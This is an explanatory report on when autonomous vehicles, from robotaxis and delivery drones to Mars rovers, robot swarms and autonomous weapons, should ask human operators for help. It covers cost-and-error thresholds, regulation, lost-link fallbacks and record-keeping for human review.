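All seven companies generally require a driver's licence, but their other requirements differ. Aurora wants at least five years of driving history, and Tesla wants a US licence held for at least three years. May Mobility asks for remote operations experience and prefers a degree in a related field. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days and employs a few who could not get a licence because of a physical disability. About half of Waymo's remote assistance workforce is in the Philippines. These agents hold licences that the Philippine authorities recognise, pass an English test and receive training in US road rules. Waymo keeps its most complex work for its senior team in the United States.

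A licence shows that someone once met a general driving standard, but it is weaker evidence that they can spot a stop arm on a screen within seconds. Waymo also requires its agents to pass a test for each type of request and recertify every six months, which better measures the skill needed to answer a school bus prompt. The Austin agent's mistake suggests that the test for that prompt was too easy or that passing it did not guarantee careful work later, but we can't tell which from one mistake.

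In CSIRO's simulation, robots that used the learned policy explored 7% more ground with expert help than with novice help. Even with novice help, they explored 9% more than robots that followed fixed rules and had expert help, so the timing of questions mattered more than the helper's skill. The result may not carry over to judging bus signals, where one bad answer can matter more than average progress.

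### What lawmakers have proposed

In his letter asking NHTSA to investigate the industry, Markey (2026) accepts that operators are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important safeguard, but argues that without proper oversight they can introduce new risks. On the same day, 31 March, his office announced that he was preparing a bill to set standards for operator location, latency, qualifications and reporting. The blogger Brandon Donnelly describes proposed legislation that would also limit how many vehicles one operator can oversee and require operators to work in the United States with a local licence.

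Most of these measures would probably not have prevented the Austin mistake. The agent was already in the United States, an ordinary delay could hardly explain the answer, and the question did not depend on local law. A limit on vehicles per operator might have helped if the agent was rushed, but nobody has published evidence that the agent was. There may still be good security or labour reasons to keep the work in the country, and a local licence could help with questions about what the law allows.

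In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues that the real question is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. In his article on the NTSB investigation, he suggests federal tests of how automated vehicles behave around school buses, and penalty points that could take them off the road after repeated violations. Such tests would be more useful if they included the remote assistant and if some of the assistant's answers were deliberately wrong.

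The reporting requirement could be most useful if it covered mistakes as well as the number of requests. Regulators would need to know what share of operators' answers are wrong for each type of request, and how many of those wrong answers the vehicles reject. Companies could estimate how many the vehicles reject by feeding false answers to their software in simulation. Waymo says it checks with every software release that its cars refuse unsafe paths as designed. It could extend those checks to false statements about what a car is looking at.

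## How the mission sets the price of asking and of error

The cost of asking (c) and the loss from an error (L) both depend largely on the mission. An error about a school bus can injure a child, while an error about a doorstep may only misplace a parcel. A drone that asks at the right rate on one job may therefore ask far too often or too rarely on the next, even with the same software and operator.

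### One detection, four missions

Suppose four vehicles each identify an object with 95% confidence, which leaves a 5% chance of error, while a human operator would be wrong 2% of the time. All figures in this comparison are invented. A search drone identifies a warm shape as a sun-heated rock, but it could be a survivor. A border patrol drone identifies a warm shape as a deer, but it could be a person. A delivery drone identifies a square on the ground as the customer's landing mat, but it could be a neighbour's doormat. An underwater vehicle identifies a round object as a boulder, but it could be a mine.

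| Mission | Loss from an error (L) | Cost of asking (c) | Can the vehicle wait safely? | Can the error be undone? | Asking threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for survivors | One survivor | 2 minutes of searching | Yes, while its battery lasts | Rarely | 2.3% |
| Border patrol | $500 | $20 | Yes, but the person moves on | Sometimes | 6% |
| Parcel delivery | $40 | $4 | For a few minutes | Yes | 12% |
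| Mine survey | $100,000 | $20 | Yes | Until a ship passes | 2.02% |

Delay and error in the search can both be measured in survivors lost, so neither needs a dollar value. If the drone finds one survivor in every 10 hours of flying, and darkness will end the search before it has covered the whole area, two minutes of hovering lose 2/600 of a survivor, or about 0.3%. Adding the operator's 2% gives a threshold of 2.3%, so the drone should ask. It should still ask if the question takes 10 minutes, but not if it takes more than 18, because the threshold then exceeds 5%. If the drone can photograph the shape, mark the place and keep searching while it waits, it loses almost no search time.

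On the border, a missed crossing might count as a loss of $1,000, but cameras further inland catch half of the people the drone misses, which brings L down to $500. The drone can circle safely while it waits, but the person keeps moving and the rest of the drone's stretch of border goes unwatched, so a question costs $10 for the operator and $10 for the gap. With a threshold of 6%, the drone should act alone. But if anyone crossing that day might be dying of heat, the drone is also searching for survivors and should ask.

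Leaving a parcel on the wrong doorstep costs $40, because a courier can fetch it or the company can replace it. At a 5% chance of error, the expected loss is $2, and the drone should deliver without asking. If there is instead a 5% chance that a child is on the lawn, the loss might be $100,000. Lowering the parcel would then have an expected loss of $5,000, and asking an operator who is wrong 2% of the time would still leave an expected loss of about $2,000. Flying the parcel back and trying again later might cost $15, so the drone should do that without asking.

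If a missed mine has a 1% chance of later destroying a $10 million ship, the expected loss L is $100,000. Asking costs little because ships can stay out of the area until analysts have reviewed the recordings. The vehicle should therefore submit all its doubtful objects together at the end of the survey. Almost all of the threshold is the operator's error rate, so adding a second analyst with a sonar image from another angle would lower the threshold more than making questions cheaper would. If that cut the human error rate to 0.5%, the threshold would fall to about 0.5%.

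The delivery drone needs a different policy for each of its two uncertainties, so a single setting for the whole vehicle doesn't work. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) likewise reports that it is difficult to assign one level of autonomy to any vehicle, because each activity in a mission can involve a different mix of human and machine.

### Clark's case for the middle

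Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, applies this reasoning to whole fleets. According to Seapower's *Analyst*, he told an industry conference that most unmanned military vehicles either carry out surveillance independently or depend entirely on a remote human. He wants developers to build more for the "messy middle", where human involvement varies.

His best example is the MQ-4C Triton, a naval surveillance drone that can operate on its own. But if commanders want to use it to find targets for missiles, people have to operate its sensors and tell it where to go.

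Clark also mentions unmanned boats that the US Navy expected to run for months but that need attention after about a week. This is weaker support for his argument, because the boats need fuel and repairs, and software that judged better when to ask for help would not change that. His estimate that 90% of the Defense Department's missions lie in the middle is best read as a rough judgement.

He concedes that commanders find it hard to build a force around such vehicles because they don't know how much intervention each mission will need. Records of how often the vehicles request help on each mission would help. If a drone needs one minute of help an hour on patrol and 20 minutes an hour when it looks for targets, one person could serve at most 60 drones on patrol but only three looking for targets. Staffing based on an average across both missions would be wrong for each.

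### When the best choice for the vehicle is bad for the mission

The search drone's threshold of 2.3% is based only on the two minutes of searching that the drone itself loses when it asks a question. Suppose it flies in a line of five drones that sweep a valley side by side, and the other four have to hold their positions while it waits. A question then takes up 10 minutes of search time across the five drones, which raises the threshold to 3.7%.

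A question may also take a minute from the coordinator, who is guiding rescuers to survivors already found. If that minute is worth 20 minutes of one drone's searching, the question uses the equivalent of 30 minutes in total, and the threshold for asking rises to 7%. A drone with a 5% chance of error should then mark the place and fly on, although asking would be right if only its own delay counted.

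Some missions also require a vehicle to ask more questions than its own losses would justify. If a cheap drone scouting a bridge for a relief convoy wrongly reports that the bridge is sound, the drone is unharmed but the first truck may fall through, so the drone's L has to include the loss of the truck.

Sometimes accepting the loss of a vehicle is best for the mission. Suppose a $500 drone has a 30% chance of crashing if it flies through a damaged doorway, and a minute of its commander's attention is worth $200. Even a perfect answer would save only $150 on average, so the drone should go ahead without asking. By the usual formula, it should ask only when its chance of crashing exceeds 42%. A $500,000 aircraft in a similar position should ask above about 2%. The $500 drone's threshold would have to be lower if the drone carried the team's only thermal camera or could fall on somebody.

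### One commander and more than 100 robots

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested a very high ratio of robots to people in its OFFSET programme, which was preparing for small infantry units to use swarms of 250 or more aircraft and ground robots, according to The Engineer's *100 strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*. In the final exercise, at Fort Campbell, one person in a virtual-reality headset directed 130 robots as they scouted mock buildings, according to Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm*.

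If each of those 130 robots asked one 30-second question an hour, the commander would need 65 minutes per hour to answer them. If the commander could spend half of each hour on questions, each robot could ask one about every two hours and ten minutes. A swarm this large has to resolve nearly all routine uncertainties without a person, even when a person would have given better answers.

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. The study used an algorithm to estimate a commander's overall workload from five components, including cognitive and physical load. Its conclusions draw on twelve shifts in the final exercise and on earlier exercises in which a trained commander deployed swarms for up to three hours at a time. Commanders also reported their workload, stress and fatigue every 10 minutes, according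 to Oregon State University, where Adams works.

The commander completed the missions even though the estimated workload often exceeded the level that the researchers treat as overload. This is good evidence that one trained person can direct a large swarm in a mock town, but weaker evidence that the workload was acceptable, because a commander can miss things and still complete a mission, and because the team that fielded the swarm also took the measurements.

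ZME Science reports that the commander's overload often came from having to devise new tactics or reconsider who should do which task, rather than from the number of robots. This replanning is the commander's main work, so minor questions should wait until it is finished.

Adams also thinks the results could be used in parcel delivery, where she expects one person will have to be responsible for very large numbers of drones. She told The Engineer that the work was a first step. Delivery drones should be easier to supervise than a swarm that scouts buildings because their decisions are more routine, but they fly over people who haven't agreed to take part in an exercise.

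### Measuring what a person adds

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) examined how much human operators contribute to a search mission by comparing team scores when they worked with the robots and when the robots worked alone. The study ran 16 outdoor missions, lasting 10 hours in total, with robots and operators from the CSIRO team. The missions were modelled on DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, in which teams of robots explore a large unknown area and try to find as many objects as possible, much as they would look for survivors after a disaster.

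A team score includes effects that a single robot's record leaves out. If an operator helps one robot through a doorway while two others stand idle, the helped robot's record improves, but the team may find fewer objects.

A comparison like this can show whether a mission needs an operator, but not how often the robots should ask for help. Suppose a team finds 10 objects without an operator and 12 with one who answers 40 questions. On average, each answer adds a twentieth of an object. But five of the answers may have led to both extra finds, and the other 35 to none. A designer who set the threshold for asking by the average would keep all 40 questions.

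CSIRO's later trial with the four-legged robot Spot is more useful for choosing a threshold, because a person supervised every session and only the alerts changed. An organisation planning a new mission would need the earlier comparison to decide whether to assign an operator, and the Spot trial to decide what the vehicles should ask.

### Settling questions before launch

Operators can answer some questions before a vehicle sets out. The National Research Council notes that even highly autonomous vehicles need people to give them objectives, rules of engagement and operating limits. A search team might tell its drones to treat any warm shape larger than a dog as a possible person, allow them to land on any flat roof in the district, and have them search the school before the warehouses. Each instruction replaces requests that the drones would otherwise send during the search, when the team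 has the least time to answer.

OFFSET commanders assigned tasks to many robots at once by choosing a "play", a tactic prepared in advance for a group of robots. Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes minor adjustments to it. If no play fit, the commander had to work out something new during the mission, which was when overload often occurred.

Advance instructions save operators' attention but can't reflect later changes. Suppose a delivery company's drones are unsure where to leave 100 parcels a day. At $4 a question, asking an operator about all of them costs $400. An instruction that the customer gave with the order, such as "behind the shed", is free, but it may be out of date if a dog has since got loose there. If these instructions are wrong 6% of the time and operators are wrong 2% of the time, relying on the instructions causes four more errors a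 day. At $40 an error, that costs $160, so the company saves $240 a day. Asking would be cheaper if an error cost more than $100.

Permissions can also differ in whether the operator must approve an action or step in to stop it. Under "management by consent", a term from a US programme for unmanned combat aircraft, the system recommends an action and prompts the operator at key points. Under "management by exception", it acts and keeps the operator informed, and the operator can cancel or redirect the action within a set time. For the search drones, switching to management by exception would remove the prompt before each route change, and a bad change would waste only a few minutes. Management by exception would work poorly for lowering a parcel, because the operator can't cancel the drop once the parcel is on the ground.

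Operators can recover some of the lost flexibility by revising their instructions during the mission. *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an operator add or cancel a mission, change its deadline or priority, or move robots from one mission to another. The fleet then works out the details again. In one simulation, 80 robots completed 30 tasks made up of 450 subtasks, so each task the operator had to think about covered 15 subtasks on average.

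This helps only if somebody notices that an instruction no longer fits. A drone told to skip a row of houses that rescuers have already checked will keep skipping them after an aftershock, and nothing will prompt it to ask. Instructions should therefore lapse after a set time, or when the vehicle leaves a set area or detects a change specified in advance by the person who gave them. The vehicle can then ask whether the old instruction still applies.

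### Approvals that confidence cannot remove

Permission given in advance can replace a help request, but not an approval that law or policy requires. A designer can tell the two apart by asking whether the vehicle would still have to send the message if it were 99.9% sure of its decision.

The best-known US policy in this area is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires designs to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, though many people believe it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the policy calls for human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but does not require manual control. The appropriate level of judgment can differ between weapons, settings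 and even functions of the same weapon.

Most of the approvals the directive does require come long before a mission. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. It generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden attacks by striking objects rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, and a law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the department to tell Congress about any waiver.

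During a mission, the rules depend on the type of weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets that an operator has selected, even if its software identifies other targets with high confidence. The operator can select a specific group in one decision, such as a particular formation of tanks, but cannot select every tank of a certain model. This lets the operator make fewer decisions while still choosing the targets.

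The directive also contains something close to a help request. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must get more input from an operator before continuing, or else end the attack. This requirement depends on limits that people set beforehand rather than on the software's estimate of its own error.

The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, so it doesn't cover the four vehicles compared earlier. It might cover an armed version if the Defense Department operated it. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its mission, environment or targets become substantially different from those the officials reviewed, even if its software hasn't changed.

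The directive may be changing. The January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. That deadline passed on 3 September. On 23 September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the senior review before development and before fielding as current policy. It also points out that developers can retrain software on fresh battlefield data faster than officials can test it, and suggests placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms so that the review can proceed alongside development. Congress may also add rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate draft with uncertain prospects and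 a House version that leaves more to the Pentagon.

Required approvals also affect how often vehicles should ask for help. If approvals take 40 minutes of an operator's hour, only 20 minutes remain for everything else, and each help request uses a larger share of the time left. Fleet managers should record approvals and help requests separately. Otherwise the combined total may hardly fall as the software improves, and a manager could conclude that the vehicles still need as much help as before.

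Human approval is also a weak safeguard if the person has no time to think. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that involve AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If software proposes 60 targets an hour, one person has a minute to review each. At 600 an hour, the person has six seconds, though the record would still show an approval for each. A policy that requires human approval should also limit how fast the software can request it.

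How much judgement an approval needs depends on the setting. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse their sensors. He opposes them in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that more data and computing power won't give software the judgement to tell which.

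Ramos draws on his own mistake as a Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, so he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. His story shows that a human's error rate can be high in the setting where he most wants a human to decide, so accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a human should have to approve an attack. Responsibility is a separate reason to require approval. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision had been his. He also thinks that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. When approval is required, such software could show the operator any evidence against the attack before the operator decides.

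## Asking over a slow, broken or revealing link

An extra tenth of a second of delay on the link hardly matters when a robotaxi asks for help. Other unmanned vehicles have much worse connections. A Mars rover can lose a day's work while it waits for an answer, an aircraft flying through radio jamming may never get one, and an undersea vehicle that surfaces to ask can give away its position. For these vehicles, much of the downside of asking comes from the communication itself, and designers have to plan for questions that nobody answers.

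### Mars, where an answer can take a day

A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, but the planning routine on Earth delays answers much longer. Engineers plan each day of the Perseverance rover's work in advance and mark areas where it must stay or must not go, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) from JPL, the NASA laboratory that built the rover. As the rover drives, its AutoNav software looks up to 15 metres ahead and steers around obstacles without help. NASA compares this to crossing a desert with at most one phone call a day.

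Until 2026, uncertainty about its position was the main limit on how far the Perseverance rover could drive without instructions. The rover tracks its movement by comparing camera images, and small errors can add up to 35 metres on a long drive. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) explains that as the uncertainty grows, the software enlarges the forbidden areas on its map and shrinks the safe ones until no path is left. The rover then stops and waits while experts on Earth match its photographs to images from orbit and send back its location. Vandi Verma, who leads the mission's robotics engineering, described the message as "You're not lost, you're safe. Keep going". The wait can last a day or more, even though the answer lets the rover continue as planned.

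In February 2026, the rover began finding its own position by comparing its photographs with a stored map. The calculation takes about two minutes and is accurate to about 25 centimetres. It was right every time in tests on data from 264 earlier stops, though the true error rate could be as high as about 1% (95% upper bound). Because the processor has some faulty memory, the rover repeats the calculation and accepts the result only if two runs agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. This catches memory faults but not a mistake that the method makes every time. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first attempt on 2 February failed and the next two agreed.

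Mars rovers now do far more of their own driving. Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, drove about 5% of their distance with an early version of AutoNav, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) puts Curiosity's share at about 6.2%. Perseverance's share was above 90% in December 2025 and again in October 2026, when its total distance reached a record 45.22 kilometres.

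The 90% figure overstates how much the rover decides, because Verma and colleagues count as autonomous driving the stretches where the rover mapped the ground but followed a path from Earth without using the map. By September 2024, these stretches made up 15% of the rover's distance, and it was free to steer around hazards for 75%. The 75% share was unchanged in December 2025, even though the rover had since climbed the steep rim of a crater.

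In spring 2024, Perseverance entered rocky, sloping ground where AutoNav often could not find a path it considered safe. Human planners took over for two months. The rover averaged 43 metres per driving day, compared with 130 metres on days when it used AutoNav, though the harder ground accounts for some of that difference. Engineers then ran thousands of simulated drives and raised the steepest slope that AutoNav could plan to cross from 16 degrees to 20, and later to 24. The rover stopped less often for lack of a path. To protect it from tipping, engineers kept a separate limit that stops the rover if it actually tilts more than 25 degrees.

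Engineers still inspect every patch of rock the rover's arm grinds before it places instruments a few centimetres away, because grinding can fracture the rock. But they have automated the earlier choice of where to grind, which cut the work from three planning cycles to two. To do this, they accepted 87% confidence in the drill's position where a miss would only spoil a measurement or halt the work, but kept 99.7% where a miss could damage the rover. The first six attempts all succeeded, but six are too few to reveal an uncommon failure.

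Suppose a Mars rover loses one Martian day each time it asks Earth a question, and the answer is always right. If a mistake would leave the rover stuck for 30 days, it should ask when its chance of error is above 3.3%. If a mistake would end a mission with 800 days left, roughly the length of Perseverance's current extension, the threshold falls to 0.125%, so the rover should ask about even a small risk to its survival.

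Software can also take over some of the work on Earth. In December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 metres and, two days later, 246 metres along waypoints chosen by generative AI, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*. Engineers first checked the commands on a virtual copy of the rover. This saves planners time, but the rover still has to wait for its plan. Alternatively, the rover can choose within limits set in advance. *AEGIS*, described in *Space AI* (2025), uses scientists' stated priorities to pick rocks to measure when nobody on Earth is in contact.

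### When the link fails in flight

Jamming drowns out a radio signal with noise, which can cut an aircraft off from its operator. If it also blocks GPS, the aircraft may be unable to determine its exact position. Most aircraft can't stop and wait for a day, so the operator has to choose before take-off what the aircraft will do if it loses contact.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described what such a fallback should contain in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice to air traffic controllers. Under the notice, a link counts as lost if either the uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, or the downlink, which reports the aircraft's status, fails. The aircraft then follows a programmed route with set altitudes, places to circle, and points where the flight can be ended deliberately if recovery isn't feasible. Some aircraft automatically transmit the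 code 7400 so that controllers know to look up the procedure and clear the way. The FAA moved the notice into its standing instructions for controllers in 2017.

Engineers can test lost-link routes against recorded traffic before aircraft need them, since a route that looks safe without traffic may be dangerous at a busy hour. In *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, researchers flew eleven simulated aircraft along each lost-link route into a Texas airport, ten minutes apart, among recorded tracks of about 4,700 real flights, and counted how many other aircraft each one came too close to.

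DARPA's CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) programme developed software for groups of aircraft that had lost contact with their commander. According to DARPA (2019), procedures at the time required at least one operator per aircraft, and an aircraft that lost contact returned to its last programmed mission. With CODE, one person could command several aircraft, which would share information and adapt the mission among themselves if the link failed.

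DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of tests in Arizona with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. After a commander gave the aircraft objectives, the testers cut communications and GPS for extended periods. The aircraft searched for targets and carried out simulated attacks, including on targets that appeared unexpectedly. In a final demonstration in February 2019, six real aircraft flew with up to 14 simulated ones. DARPA ended its part in the programme that year, and the Navy's aviation command took over the software.

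The tests showed that aircraft could continue a mission without live instructions, but DARPA published no error rates, so it is unclear how the aircraft's decisions compared with a commander's. The real aircraft in the tests also had about a tenth of the speed and performance of those DARPA had in mind. Losing the link doesn't give an aircraft new authority. If a weapon may attack only targets selected by an operator, it may not add others when it loses contact.

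The FAA's procedures suit shared airspace, where an aircraft that has lost its link should behave predictably so that controllers can keep others away. CODE is better suited to a battlefield, where a fixed route may take the aircraft towards a new threat and adapting can be worth the loss of predictability.

An Air Force adviser on CODE said its software could also run on ground vehicles, which have more fallbacks. A truck can stop, although that may be dangerous if whoever is jamming the signal can see it. It could also drive back along its tracks to the last place where it had a signal, if the route is still clear.

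### When asking gives the vehicle away

Seawater blocks most radio signals, so an undersea vehicle usually has to surface to use a radio, which takes time and energy. It can communicate by sound while submerged, but this is slow and others may hear it. A surface vessel can transmit at any time, but an opponent's receivers may be able to trace the signal.

In April 2003, the US Navy exercise Fleet Battle Experiment Kilo tested an undersea vehicle that worked with a submarine. According to the National Research Council, the vehicle used video and intercepted radio and radar signals to detect, map and avoid surface threats. It sent the submarine each threat's type, location and bearing, and the submarine could send it targets to identify. The vehicle could avoid a threat without waiting for instructions, and a message with three facts can be far shorter than a video. The Council's 2005 report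 also found that undersea vehicles were ahead of aircraft and ground vehicles at identifying targets by themselves. Their poor communications are a likely reason, and the needs of mine hunting probably contributed.

In the earlier mine survey, a missed mine cost $100,000 on average, an analyst was wrong 2% of the time, and each question cost $20 because the vehicle could wait until the end to ask. If the survey were in hostile waters and ships needed the answers before it ended, the vehicle would have to surface and risk being found. Surfacing carries a 0.5% chance of losing a $2 million vehicle, which is $10,000 on average, and uses $500 of time and battery. Surfacing to ask about a single object would raise the threshold for asking from 2.02% to about 12.5%.

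Bundling questions spreads the cost of surfacing. With ten questions per trip, each costs about $1,070 and the threshold for asking falls to 3.1%. The vehicle doesn't need to wait for ten questions, though. If it has a 5% chance of error on each doubtful object, an answer saves about $2,980 after paying the analyst. One to three answers save less than the $10,500 for surfacing, but four save $11,920, so the vehicle should surface once it has four questions.

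The vehicle has to be able to leave each decision open until it surfaces. It can mark a possible mine and move on, but it can't postpone avoiding a ship. If many vehicles will surface at the same time, designers also need to limit how many questions each one bundles, or the operators will face a backlog.

### Choosing a fallback and asking early

If an answer may not arrive, the value of a question depends on what the vehicle will do without it. Let r be the chance that a reply arrives in time. If the vehicle will otherwise carry out its own plan, the question helps only when the reply gets through, and the threshold becomes

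p > h + c/(rL)

In the earlier $1,000 example, the threshold is 3% with a perfect link and rises to 6% if only one reply in four gets through. This assumes that the question costs $10 whether or not anyone replies, and that waiting adds no cost.

A vehicle can avoid some of this loss by asking while the link still works. Suppose a drone carrying medical supplies is about to enter a valley where its link has a 20% chance of surviving. Inside, it has a 30% chance of having to choose between two landing sites. It would choose wrongly 20% of the time, and an operator would do so 2% of the time. If a question costs $10, whether or not it gets through, and an error costs $1,000, asking now saves $44 on average, even though the drone may never need the answer. Waiting to see whether it needs to ask saves about $8. The drone should ask early unless the link has more than about an 87% chance of surviving.

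An operator who is asked early may know less. If early answers were wrong 8% of the time, asking now would save $26, which is still better than waiting. If the link had a 60% chance of surviving, though, waiting would be slightly better. The more the scene is likely to change, the more reliable the drone's evidence that the link will fail needs to be before it asks early.

Designers should also test the fallback before the vehicle depends on it. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) points out that engineers can try out some capabilities gradually during a slow rover mission, but those on a spacecraft flying past a planet have to work the first time. For a boat, engineers could simulate a lost link close to harbour, while the operator can still take over.

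### When silence could mean yes

Over a poor link, a vehicle can send a default plan that takes effect at a set time unless someone objects, rather than wait for approval. This approach, called management by exception, saves operators from replying to plans they agree with, but it works only if an objection can reach the vehicle.

An unmanned supply boat outside a harbour might send the message "I will enter the channel at 14:00 unless you object" and receive no reply. The boat could not tell whether the operator agreed, never received the message because the downlink failed, or sent an objection that was lost on the uplink.

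Let g be the chance that an operator who saw the plan would object, and f the chance that the objection would fail to reach the boat, for any reason. After silence, the probability that the operator would have objected is

g × f / (1 − g + g × f)

Suppose the chance that the operator objects (g) is 10%, entering against an objection would lose $1 million on average, and waiting for the next tide costs $40,000. If the chance that an objection fails to arrive (f) is 20%, the probability that the boat has missed one, given that it received none, is 2.2%. Entering then has an expected loss of about $22,000, so the boat should enter. If f is 90%, receiving no objection lowers the probability of one only from 10% to 9.1%. The expected loss is then about $91,000, so the boat should wait.

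The two risks may also be connected. Whoever is jamming the link may have mined the channel too, which would make the operator object. If jamming raises g from its usual 10% to 40%, entering after silence has an expected loss of $375,000. A boat that still used 10% would underestimate the risk just when it was highest.

A regular signal can help distinguish consent from a dead link. A computer on shore could acknowledge the plan, then send a short signal every minute until 14:00. If the signals stop before then, the boat waits. The boat only has to listen for the signals, so they don't reveal its position as a reply might. If the signals cut f to 2%, the expected loss from entering falls to about $2,200.

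But an automatic acknowledgement doesn't prove that anyone read the plan. If there is a 30% chance that the operator was busy and missed it, the expected loss is at least $32,000, close to the $40,000 for waiting. The operator's screen could send a notice when someone opens the plan, but approving it would then take only one more click. Default plans therefore save the most effort on routine choices, where a missed objection would do little harm.

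An opponent who knows the rule can also exploit it by jamming the link, which can push a bad plan through if silence means "go" or hold up the boat if it means "stop". The default should be an action that the company or commander can accept in both cases. For the supply boat, that probably means staying outside the channel unless someone tells it to enter. A survey boat could safely treat silence as consent to swap the order of two search areas. Silence can't replace an approval that the law requires, however good the link is.

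### Keeping unanswered questions

A vehicle that acts alone because the link is too slow, unreliable or revealing for it to ask for help should store the question it would have asked. It should also record its options, its confidence and what happened next, so that people can review the decision once the link is usable again. They can then correct the result if there is still time, or change the vehicle's instructions.

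After the trouble in 2024, Perseverance's engineers reviewed every earlier fault related to AutoNav. They found, for example, that the rover did not need the full 25 centimetres of clearance it had been leaving under its body, so they cut the requirement to 20 centimetres. Later that year, the rover's cameras failed to track its movement across 75 metres of featureless ground, which ended drives on two days. For the next drive, planners instructed the rover to require only one successful position check every 20 metres, which removed the need for repeated stops. They knew the rover could free itself even if its wheels slipped for that distance.

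If a vehicle stores only the questions it wants to ask, its record covers the decisions it was unsure about and leaves out the rest. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a similar problem with two autonomous vehicles that measured chlorophyll at sea. They changed course to map patches of plankton, then used the maps to decide where to take samples. Because they concentrated on places that looked promising, the maps gave a biased picture of the whole area. A vehicle that stores questions should therefore also store a sample of its confident decisions.
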